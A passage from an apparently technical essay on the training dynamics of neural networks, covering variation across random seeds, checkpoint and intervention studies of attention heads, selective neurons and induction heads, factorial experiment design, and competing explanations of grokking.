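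The formula also helps identify real differences. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points when the formula predicted 0.22, so some of those networks were probably better than others. Jordan also found real differences when training is unstable, as fine-tuning the larger version of BERT can be, and when the test data differ systematically from the training data. The swapped sentences differ from the training data in this way. Even on a test of only 100 sentences, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, far too small for 100 runs to range from 0% to 66%.

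Networks of equal quality can behave differently on a given input. Only 36.2% of Jordan's fully trained networks classified one test image correctly. The training recipe made that image hard, but which networks failed on it depended on chance. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat seed-specific details as noise. That is reasonable for comparing recipes, but explaining why one particular model failed requires those details.

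### Repeating the pre-training of language models

Sellam and colleagues extended the design to pre-training with *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of 25 BERT models with different seeds. Only five of them have checkpoints from partway through training, as van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues note in *PolyPythias* (2025). Their own collection has 50 Pythia models, which predict the next word of a text, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run has 154 checkpoints.

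Average accuracy at a given size was similar across seeds, but the models often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62%. Kappa was higher early in training, at about 0.7, possibly because all the models at first settled on the same wrong answers.

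Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their loss had also jumped during training, so chance variation in benchmark scores does not fully explain the difference.

To see how these runs went wrong, the team used a method from Hu and colleagues that computes statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and spread, and fits a hidden Markov model to them. The model groups checkpoints with similar statistics into a few states and estimates how runs move between them. The stable runs passed through the states in the same order. The two unusual runs departed from this order long before their scores dropped. They entered one state too early, skipped the next, and later returned to an earlier one.

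The evidence that such paths can predict how well a model will turn out is weaker. At the largest size, the time spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final scores, but this mostly reflects the two failed runs. At the three smallest sizes, it accounted for between 41% and 75%. With ten runs and five states, a regression would explain about 44% of the variation on average even if the states were irrelevant. Reliable prediction also required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which point stopping a bad run would save little computation.

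Hu and colleagues found that the variety of paths training runs follow depends on the training setup. All 40 of their CIFAR-100 image classifiers followed the same path, while runs learning modular addition followed several. Some of these paths included a detour, their term for a state that some runs skip and that is associated with slower learning. When they removed batch normalisation and the connections that let signals bypass layers, detours appeared in the image classifiers too. Changes that stabilised training removed detours from the modular addition runs. The amount of variation between seeds therefore depends partly on other training causes, and a measurement of it may not hold for another setup.

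### Runs that split into groups

An average over seeds can be misleading if the runs fall into separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs did well and others failed, with few in between.

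If a share p of the runs succeeds, the average score is

p · (average of the successes) + (1 − p) · (average of the failures)

Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that a larger model raises the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.6. The average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Someone who trained one model of each size could easily mistake this shift in probability for a sudden breakthrough. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models. The probability of success mostly rose gradually, with one abrupt change when networks reached three layers and successful runs first appeared. Runs still split into successful and failed groups when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so marking answers simply right or wrong did not cause the split.

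In this example, going from the smaller model to the larger one raises the average by 17 points, but individual runs do not have to change by that amount. Some might gain 85 points, most might not change, and a few might lose 85. The averages and the two success rates do not show how many runs fall into each category. The same is true of a change to the data or the reward, so an effect averaged over seeds can be a poor guide to what that change did to one model.

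Zhao and colleagues also varied the data. They trained models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. Given "The dog that can swim will bark", a model that has learned English grammar should move the main verb's auxiliary and produce "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the questions in the training data fitted both rules. The team varied the share of the other training sentences whose structure favours the grammatical rule. When the share was 10%, some runs scored 0% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, and the rest scored 80% to 100%. Even when the share was 100%, some runs learned the wrong rule, so the data affected how likely a run was to learn the grammatical rule, but the seed still determined which runs did.

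They tried something similar with larger language models from the Qwen2.5 family, but to save money they randomised only the last attention layer and the output layer before training further. The 80 versions per setting share almost everything the original model had learned, so they probably understate the variation between complete reruns. When 10% of the training data was multiple-choice questions, the versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into those that learned the answer format and those that did not, while every version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it. With more than 20%, all versions of the smaller model learned it too, so model size mattered less for learning the format when there was enough data.

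Some runs do not settle in either group. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) saved question-forming models every 2,000 steps and tested which rule each checkpoint followed. They measured instability by total variation, which adds up the changes in accuracy between successive checkpoints. A run that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% has a total variation of 100 points, while one that climbs to 100%, falls back to 0% and returns to 100% has 300. Runs became stable only if they settled on one of the two rules. The mix of training data affects which rule a model learns and how often runs are unstable, but some seeds never settled, whatever the mix. For an unstable run, the rule in the finished model may depend on when the developers stopped training.

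### Comparing mechanisms across a population

To compare a mechanism across seeds, researchers first have to find it in each model. They have to identify attention heads by their function, because a head in one run has no special relation to the head in the same position in another. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how strongly each head linked "lamb" to the word before it, and how well the model's representations matched people's judgments of whether two uses had related meanings.

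In the main run of Pythia-14M, two heads in the third layer strengthened at about the time the model's match with human judgments improved, around steps 1,000 to 2,000. Ablating the heads Rivière and Trott had identified made the model worse at the task. They also reproduced the analysis of development across the model's nine other seeds, which makes it less likely that the link between such heads and word meaning was an accident of one run. However, the match with human judgments was weak in this small model, explaining only 15% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 52% in Pythia-410M.

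Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used a much larger population of models to test whether a mechanism predicts behaviour. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could get every training example right by checking either that the string had equally many opening and closing brackets or that they were properly nested. The string "())(" distinguishes the two rules, because the counts match but the third bracket closes nothing. Most models followed one rule or the other on such strings, but a small group looked only at the first bracket.

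The team examined the models' attention only on familiar strings. Some heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones, which is the information the nesting rule needs. Models with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. The models differed in depth, number of heads and weight decay as well as in seed, so these settings could have produced both the heads and the rule. But the link held within both the two-layer and the three-layer models, and attention improved predictions of which rule a model would apply even when the settings were known.

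Li and colleagues ablated the heads by forcing every one to spread its attention evenly, then tested the models on the unfamiliar strings again. Models whose heads consistently singled out the misplaced positions got worse at applying the nesting rule. But models with a more common type of head, which switches between the misplaced positions and the others depending on how the string ends, got better. These heads therefore interfered with nesting, even though their presence was a sign that a model had learned to nest.

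A common cause can explain this. If learning the nesting rule tends to produce such heads as a by-product, they will be more common in models that nest, even if they do harm. Li and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that the heads may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are vestigial, because weight decay, which usually removes structures a model no longer needs, made them more common. In a second experiment, with 79 question-forming models, heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted the grammatical rule, but ablating them changed almost nothing, so a correlation across models can predict behaviour and still be misleading about how it works.

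A lack of correlation can also mislead, as Saphra warned about the grammatical heads in the MultiBERTs. Suppose a mechanism raises a score by one point for each unit of its strength, and everything else gives the score a standard deviation of one point. If the mechanism's strength varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with the score is 0.71. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the correlation is 0.20, although the mechanism affects the score just as strongly. With 25 models, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, so researchers would probably miss the effect. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a similar problem with their training paths. The early changes of state may occur at such similar times in every run that researchers cannot tell by comparing seeds whether these changes are connected to the formation of circuits.

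### What a change of seed leaves together

In *PolyPythias*, a new seed changed the initial weights and the order of the data. It also changed the training sequences themselves, because the software shuffled the documents before joining them and cutting them to length. A difference between two of those runs could come from any of these changes. Other research does not settle whether initial weights or data order matters more. In Jordan's review of earlier studies, two found that the initial weights had more influence on differences in predictions, and one found that data order had more influence on performance. Another found that changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much disagreement between runs as a completely new seed. If training amplifies tiny differences this strongly, it may make little sense to attribute separate shares of the variation to weights and data order.

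Researchers can vary the initial weights and the data order separately. Li and colleagues combined five sets of initial weights with three data orders for each of their 18 configurations, so they could compare runs that shared one and differed in the other.

Changing the seed also can't show the effects of causes that all the runs share. If every run uses the same reward and shows the same habit, the reward may be the whole cause of the habit or have no effect on it.

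The largest obstacle is still the computation needed to repeat a large run. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with the Llama-2-7B architecture but never released the checkpoints. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial data, such as strings of brackets, improves language models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. It repeated only one comparison, using three seeds at 3 billion parameters on one data mixture. A single standard run at that size took about 1,136 GPU-hours.

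At 3 billion parameters, the warm-up raised average benchmark scores by 1.8 points on one data mixture and by 0.0 on another. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for a property of the data that would explain this gap. They ruled out the shares of mathematics and web text but did not settle on another explanation. Each figure comes from one run with the warm-up and one without, so part of the gap could be due to chance. The reported error bars cannot rule this out, because they measure variation between checkpoints of the same runs.

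Even with three seeds, a researcher can easily miss an occasional failure. Two of the ten largest *PolyPythias* runs went wrong, and three runs picked at random from those ten would have a 47% chance of including neither.

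## Evidence from checkpoints and from changes made during training

Comparing finished models can show that a mechanism and an ability tend to occur together, but not which came first. Checkpoints from a single run can show the order. If researchers also change the training, for instance by keeping the mechanism from forming, they can test whether the ability depends on it.

### What order and timing can show

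Suppose that attention heads that track grammar appear in a language model at step 20,000, and that the model's grammar improves at step 25,000. The heads can't be a result of that improvement. The model may have needed them to improve, or an earlier change, such as better representations of individual words, may have led to both. The two may also be unrelated, with the heads being quicker to learn.

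Delaying the heads by 10,000 steps would distinguish between some of these possibilities. If the model's grammar can't improve without the heads, it should not improve before step 30,000. Otherwise, it should still improve at step 25,000, provided that the method used to delay the heads changed nothing else.

Researchers also need a rule for when a change begins. Chen and colleagues, who studied such heads in BERT, date the onset of a change in a measure f by finding the step t that maximises

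[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This is where the curve bends upwards most sharply. If f is 0.10 at step 15,000, 0.12 at step 20,000 and 0.40 at step 25,000, the value at step 20,000 is (0.40 − 0.12) − (0.12 − 0.10) = 0.26. The formula gives such a point for any curve, even a smooth one, so researchers still have to check that the jump is real. Accuracy, for example, can jump when the probability of the right answer rises gradually past that of the wrong one. Chen and colleagues repeated their measurements with continuous scores, and the jumps remained. The jumps also remained when they measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps, so a burst of unusually large updates does not explain them.

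Checkpoints can be too far apart to show the order of events. In the five MultiBERTs runs that have checkpoints, the heads and the grammatical ability both developed within the first 20,000 steps, and the checkpoints don't show which came first. An overall measure can also hide abrupt changes. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which the loss curve was smooth even though particular skills improved abruptly. The gains became visible only when the researchers split the loss by type of example.

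### Grammatical heads in finished models

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested how well each of BERT's 144 attention heads identified grammatical relations between words. For each word in a set of annotated newspaper sentences, a head's guess was the other word it attended to most. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always picking the word two places to the left. Another linked words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for always picking the next word. These two heads were therefore not just attending to a fixed position. Others may have been, since the best head for linking nouns to the nouns they modify scored 70.4%, compared with 70.2% for always picking the next word.

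A head can attend to a word without affecting the model's output. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates pieces of text, and that changing this attention had little effect on its predictions. Their observations did not show whether the grammatical heads had any more effect.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested whether translation models, rather than BERT, rely on such heads. They put a gate on each of the 48 heads that read the source sentence, then continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. With 38 gates closed, an English–Russian model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The gates on heads that tracked grammar or neighbouring words were the last to close. Because the model kept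 training as the gates closed, it could adapt to each loss, so the result is less open to the objection that sudden removal puts a network into an unnatural state.

The experiment makes it likely that these heads do something in a translation model, but it does not show that a model has to develop them to learn. In preliminary experiments, Voita and colleagues found that a model trimmed to a small number of heads after training scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU higher than one trained with that number from the start. The surplus heads may have helped the model learn even though the finished model hardly needed them, and removing them after training could not show whether they had.

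Across the 25 MultiBERTs, the strength of the heads did not correlate significantly with either the loss or grammar scores. Chen and colleagues then retrained BERT with three seeds and more frequent checkpoints. In every run, the heads appeared suddenly at the start of a steep fall in the loss, which lasted from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. Grammar improved only afterwards, so better grammar cannot have caused the heads.

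### Suppressing and promoting the heads

To test whether the ability depends on the heads, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L(words) + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

L(words) is BERT's ordinary loss for predicting missing words. The sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words, which the team identified with an automatic parser. For each pair, γ is the strongest attention any head gives from the first word to the second, plus the strongest any head gives from the second to the first. A positive λ penalises this attention and so suppresses the heads, while a negative λ promotes them.

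The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the correct version, such as "themselves" rather than "himself" after a plural subject. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column averages scores on other language tasks, for which the team fine-tuned each model. All figures are averages over three seeds, after 100,000 and then 300,000 steps.

| | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar score | Other language tasks |
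|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77, then 1.55 | 0.74, then 0.75 | 0.74, then 0.74 |
| Heads suppressed throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 0.67, then 0.62 | 0.69, then 0.73 |
| Heads promoted throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 0.74, then 0.77 | 0.59, then 0.63 |
| Heads suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75, then 1.55 | 0.75, then 0.76 | 0.74, then 0.75 |

Grammar scores do not jump when the heads are suppressed. This is evidence against the view that the heads are a by-product with no role in grammar, and against the view that the two just happen to develop in that order. The loss is also higher without the heads, so they probably arise because training selects for them, or for something that develops with them.

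The size of the effect is less certain. The gap in grammar scores between ordinary and suppressed models is slightly less than two standard errors at both checkpoints. Chen and colleagues call the heads necessary for grammatical capabilities, but they acknowledge that a model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these capabilities. On the other language tasks, the suppressed models scored nearly as well as the ordinary ones by 300,000 steps.

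Promoting the heads made them appear earlier, and *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* reports that the jump in grammar also came earlier. Although the promoted models had more of this structure, their loss after 100,000 steps was 0.62 higher than normal, so they gave the right word only about half as much probability, on a geometric average.

In the promoted runs, grammar began to improve before the heads had reached their full strength. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads may only need to pass a threshold. A threshold could also explain why the 25 MultiBERTs showed no correlation between the heads' strength and grammar. If every model had passed it, the remaining differences in strength would not have affected grammar. The missing correlation would then be compatible with the harm caused by suppressing the heads.

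Suppressing heads throughout training, unlike ablating them in a finished model, gives the rest of the network hundreds of thousands of steps to develop a substitute. A small effect of suppression could therefore mean that a good substitute was available, even if an ordinary model relies heavily on the heads.

### The strategy that the heads displace

The suppressed models' loss began to fall sharply at about step 6,000, well before the heads appear in an ordinary run, and for a while these models did better than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the suppressed models were instead using words from further away in the text. These models improved first at predicting a word from long stretches of context and only later from short ones, and their attention depended less on how close a word was. Ordinary models seemed to improve at all lengths at the same time, although the team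 had fewer checkpoints from that later stage and could have missed some lengths improving before others.

If the heads compete with this alternative strategy, briefly suppressing the heads might help. Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress them for different periods, then removed it. After brief suppression, the heads appeared sooner than usual and their accuracy jumped further. With longer suppression, the jump became weaker and eventually disappeared, even though the penalty was gone. Removing the penalty while the alternative strategy was developing had the worst results, damaging the model on every measure.

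Suppressing the heads for 3,000 steps gave the best result, lowering the loss at 100,000 steps from 1.77 to 1.75. The difference was significant by the team's test, but the team had chosen 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at that checkpoint, and using the same measurement to choose a setting and to report its benefit tends to exaggerate the gain. By 300,000 steps the loss was 1.55 with or without the early suppression. The predictions of suppressed and ordinary models still differed slightly more than those of pairs of ordinary models, so the suppression may have still affected behaviour after it stopped affecting the loss.

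Whether the heads help therefore depends on the stage of training. Around step 3,000 the model may be better off without them, at step 20,000 they appear just before a large gain in grammar, and a model that has gone without them for too long never develops them. An experiment that only compared suppression throughout training with no suppression would not have shown most of this.

### Class-selective neurons

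To measure how strongly a neuron in an image classifier favours one class of picture, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, compared a neuron's average activation on its favourite class, m, with its average on all the others, r:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

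Researchers had already removed selective neurons from trained networks, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos instead added a loss term that penalises or rewards average selectivity during training, and used 20 seeds for each setting.

In ResNet18, an image classifier trained on a set of small photographs called Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy at its original level, and still stronger penalties lowered it. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only 2 points. These networks evidently develop more selectivity than they need to classify images accurately,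 and it is puzzling that they develop it at all.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked class selectivity, the degree to which a neuron responds more to some classes than to others, as they trained the deep network ResNet-50 on the large ImageNet image collection. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), fell over the next few, and then settled at a lower level. It stayed high only in the last group of layers, where it is needed to classify images.

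They also ablated neurons at successive checkpoints. Removing the most selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later, especially in one of the three groups of layers, while removing random neurons did about the same damage throughout. But in these layers, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage, so even when the selective neurons mattered most, they seem to have mattered less than an average neuron.

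Changing the training gave stronger evidence. Ranadive and colleagues applied a heavy penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers during different periods:

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, and never removed | Lasting damage, still present after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 5 onwards | Almost none |
| For the first four epochs only | Early damage, from which the network recovered by epoch 20 |

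Starting the penalty after one epoch did about as little harm as starting it after five. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is critical at the beginning of training and that the selective neurons in a finished network are vestigial.

There is good evidence that the network can do without selectivity later in training. The claim that it needs selectivity at the start is weaker, because the network recovered when the penalty ended after four epochs. Only a penalty in both periods did lasting harm, so the network seems to need just one period without the penalty, early or late. Early selectivity may speed up learning without being essential, or the recovering network may have gone through its selective phase late. Measuring selectivity after the penalty ended would help decide between these explanations.

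Even when applied from the start, a penalty a twentieth as strong made little difference to ResNet-50. This helps reconcile the results with those of Leavitt and Morcos, who improved a different network with moderate penalties applied from the start. A network may benefit from somewhat less selectivity and still be harmed by having almost none in its first epoch.

The evidence that the neurons are vestigial is also incomplete. Ranadive and colleagues describe a rise and fall in the average selectivity of whole groups of layers, which does not show that the neurons selective at the end of training were also selective in the first epoch. Some might have become selective later, as by-products of something else the network was learning. Showing that a particular neuron is vestigial would require following it through the checkpoints.

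### Induction heads

Induction heads are a third structure that researchers have linked to an ability, in this case by watching the heads form during training. If a text mentions "Charles Swynnerton" and "Charles" appears again a page later, an induction head finds the earlier "Charles", attends to the word after it, and makes "Swynnerton" a more likely next word. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which records the previous word for each word in the text.

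In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) minus the average loss on the 50th. A more negative score means more in-context learning. For example, if those losses are 2.6 and 3.0, the score is −0.4.

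Olsson and colleagues examined 34 language models during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the model also acquired most of its in-context learning. The timing alone could not show that one caused the other, since many things might change in a model at once. The researchers altered the architecture in ways that affected whether and when induction heads could form, and the improvement in in-context learning changed correspondingly. They also switched off induction heads in small trained models, which greatly reduced in-context learning.

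Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence separately for different claims and models. For small models with only attention layers, they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal. For small models that also have layers of ordinary neurons, they rated the causal evidence as strong for the claim that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium for the claim that they account for most of it. For large models, the evidence for the second claim was correlational. They extended the claim to large models partly because the patterns were similar across model sizes, which suggested to them that the mechanism was the same.

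The summary "induction heads cause in-context learning" leaves out these distinctions. Its meaning also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Many researchers use the term to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, the fall in loss over a long text, partly because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviours. A head could account for most of the fall in loss and still contribute little to a particular task.

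Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, give a more detailed timeline for Pythia-6.9B. They analysed many checkpoints together to find features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable patterns in the text, and estimated how strong each feature was at each checkpoint. Features that register the previous word arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for induction mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

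One would expect this order if induction depends on information about the previous word. But Ge and colleagues worked with published checkpoints, so they could not test the dependence by preventing the earlier features from forming. Their dates for the later features are also approximate, because only 12 of their 32 checkpoints come from after step 10,000.

Induction features develop over a long period, while Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form over a short one. Both findings can be correct because the two studies measured different things. A head is a component of the network, while these features are patterns in the activations of one middle layer. The features could keep developing after the heads form, so induction heads could start in-context learning and other parts of the model could take on more of it later. Evidence that the heads and in-context learning appeared together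 could not rule this out.

### What else an intervention changes

A penalty on one structure changes weights that the rest of the network also uses, so it can create by-products, just as the ordinary loss does. A heavier penalty makes the change in that structure easier to see, but it also increases the by-products in roughly the same proportion.

Ranadive and colleagues observed one such side effect. Whether they penalised or rewarded selectivity, the network's predictions concentrated on fewer classes than usual in the first few epochs, and learning was also impaired. The harm might therefore come from disturbing a network at a sensitive time rather than from a lack of selectivity.

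A penalty can also move a structure instead of removing it. For example, individual neurons might become less selective while the same information remains in combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations. In most layers, the highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty had reduced selectivity and not just spread it across neurons. In the last two layers before the output, the highest selectivity hardly changed.

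In the experiments on grammatical heads, the most obvious side effect of penalising attention between grammatically linked words is that it also discourages attention to neighbouring words, because linked words are often next to each other. In the sentences that Clark and colleagues used, picking the next word finds the right partner for 26.3% of words overall, and for about 70% of adjectives and auxiliary verbs. The suppressed BERT models did pay less attention to nearby words, which might explain some of their trouble with grammar.

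Promotion also gives the model the parser's information about which words belong together, which BERT normally has to learn from unlabelled text. If a promoted model's grammar improves early, the heads may be responsible, or the parser's information may have helped in some other way.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might affect a factor that is entangled with the heads, but they say that it targets grammatical structure as directly as possible and that the jump in grammar always followed the heads, even when the timing of the heads was changed. This makes an unrelated side effect less likely. But if attention to neighbouring words were the real cause, the same penalty would have shifted that attention too. A control run could apply an equally strong penalty to attention between equally close words with no grammatical link. If grammar then developed normally, the case for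 the heads would be much stronger.

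## Evidence from experiments that vary several causes

Chen and colleagues changed one thing, adding a penalty on grammatical attention, and compared the result with ordinary training. This kind of comparison shows what a change does from one starting point, but the same change might have a different effect from another.

In the invented French example, developers who tried French pre-training text (A) and French fine-tuning examples (B) only separately would find effects of 5 and 7 points. They would miss the interaction because they would never train the model on both, and that model answers in French 40% of the time. Developers who removed one ingredient at a time would miss overdetermination, where either ingredient can keep the rate up without the other. A factorial experiment reveals both interactions and overdetermination because it trains models under every combination of the causes.

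### The price of every combination

For k causes with two levels each (present or absent, say) and s seeds, a full factorial experiment needs

runs = 2^k × s

Training every combination of five causes, each either present or absent, takes 160 runs with five seeds per combination, compared with 30 for a baseline and five single changes. A fractional design trains only a chosen subset of the combinations, but this makes some effects impossible to distinguish from each other.

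The extra training runs are partly offset because every run carries information about every cause. Assume, as earlier, that scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that ten models are trained under each of the four conditions. The effect of A without B then has a standard error of 4.5 points. The average effect of A has a smaller standard error, 3.2 points, because it compares twenty models with twenty. The interaction combines all four averages and has a standard error of 6.3 points. With only three seeds per condition, that rises to 11.5, so a true interaction of 23 points would be just two standard errors from zero. An experiment large enough to measure single effects can easily be too small to measure interactions.

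### Proposed causes of grokking

Grokking, the sudden generalisation that comes long after memorisation, suits experiments that vary several causes because the models are small and researchers have proposed many causes for it. Power and colleagues first described it in networks learning arithmetic. In one run in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), a network learned addition modulo 97 from a fifth of the 9,409 possible pairs. It fitted those pairs within about 1,000 steps but needed 33,000 to reach 99% accuracy on the rest.

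In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a small transformer had learned for modular addition, and used it to trace how the network changed during training. The network first memorises the training examples. It then gradually builds a circuit for the general rule while its test accuracy is still low, and finally loses the memorising components. This explains why a gradual change can look sudden in test accuracy, but not why the general circuit replaces memorisation.

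Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that it wins because of weight decay, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

L = L(answers) + α · ½‖w‖²

One circuit is more efficient than another if it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every new example, but a circuit that implements a general rule does not. Above some critical amount of data, the general circuit is therefore more efficient, and weight decay shifts the network towards it. Generalisation is delayed only if the network also learns the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one.

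Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two ready-made circuits. When the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the general circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell. When they made both circuits equally quick to learn, the test loss fell immediately. The delayed fall occurred only when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn.

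The theory also made predictions that nobody had tested. A network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalise if training continues on too little data, and a network trained on close to the critical amount of data should end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues observed both, including a network that generalised late but only to 83% accuracy. These results are stronger evidence for the theory than its fit to ordinary grokking, which other theories also explain.

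Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, emphasised the size of the initial weights instead. They argued that solutions that generalise lie within a certain range of weight sizes, while solutions that merely fit the training data also exist far above it. A network that starts with large weights quickly finds one of the latter, and then has to shrink. In a small regression task they crossed two initial sizes with three strengths of weight decay:

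| Initial weights | No weight decay | Weak decay (0.03) | Strong decay (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual size | Generalises quickly | Generalises quickly | Generalises quickly |
| Twice the usual size | Does not generalise | Generalises late | Generalises sooner |

Relative to the top-left case, adding weak weight decay alone does not change the outcome, and enlarging the weights alone stops the network from generalising at all. Only the two changes together produce grokking, so testing them one at a time would miss it.

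The delay follows from a short calculation. If decay of strength γ shrinks the weights in proportion to exp(−γt), going from size w₀ down to size w takes a time of

t = ln(w₀/w) / γ

Halving the weights takes 23 units of time when γ is 0.03 and 0.7 when it is 1. In the experiment, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to γ, while the time to fit the training data didn't depend on γ. The same team also produced grokking in image, text and molecule tasks by enlarging the initial weights. The molecule network generalised late without any weight decay, so something else must have had the same effect.

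### Late feature learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found counterexamples to any theory that says grokking requires weight decay. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew.

In their account, the delay comes from lazy training, in which a network fits the data by recombining the features it started with and hardly changes the features themselves. If those features suit the task badly, the network fits its training examples but fails on new ones until it begins to learn better features. Theory suggests that to learn a quadratic function of D inputs, a lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to D², while a network that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to D. With a number of examples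 between those amounts, a network generalises only once it learns features.

Multiplying a network's output by a larger constant makes the network lazier without changing its initial weights. Kumar and colleagues tested combinations of this constant and how well the initial features suited the task, and found the longest delays in networks that were lazy and had poorly suited features. They also eliminated grokking on the image task from *Omnigrok* by changing only the output scale. Large initial weights therefore seem to cause grokking by making the network lazy, and they are only one way to make it lazy.

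The transformer experiment is a weaker part of this evidence. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by the square of the output scale to keep early training equally fast, but *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) points out that this correction is wrong for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Grokking vanished at an output scale of 0.15, where the rule makes the learning rate 44 times as high. Common software also multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so the decay rises too. With a fixed learning rate, the trend reversed and smaller output scales delayed generalisation. The transformer result may therefore be due to faster training or stronger decay. The objection does not affect the experiments with squared error, including the two-layer network.

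### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, showed that this can stop a network from learning. Cross-entropy depends on the probability of the correct answer,

p = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

where z₁ is the correct answer's score and the other z's are the scores of the wrong ones. Once z₁ exceeds the others by more than about 16, the computer rounds the wrong answers' terms away, p becomes exactly 1, and the gradient for the correct answer becomes zero.

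Networks reach this point because, after fitting every training example, they can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all their scores, which makes their answers more confident without changing them. Prieto and colleagues found that gradients after memorisation point largely in the direction of this scaling.

They then intervened on each step. The higher the precision, the longer networks improved before learning stopped. Replacing the exponentials with StableMax, a function that grows more slowly, produced grokking without weight decay on three standard tasks, again while the weights grew. Finally, they removed the part of the gradient that points along the current weights, which mostly scales up the scores. Networks trained this way generalised without the usual delay, one of them perfectly within 400 steps.

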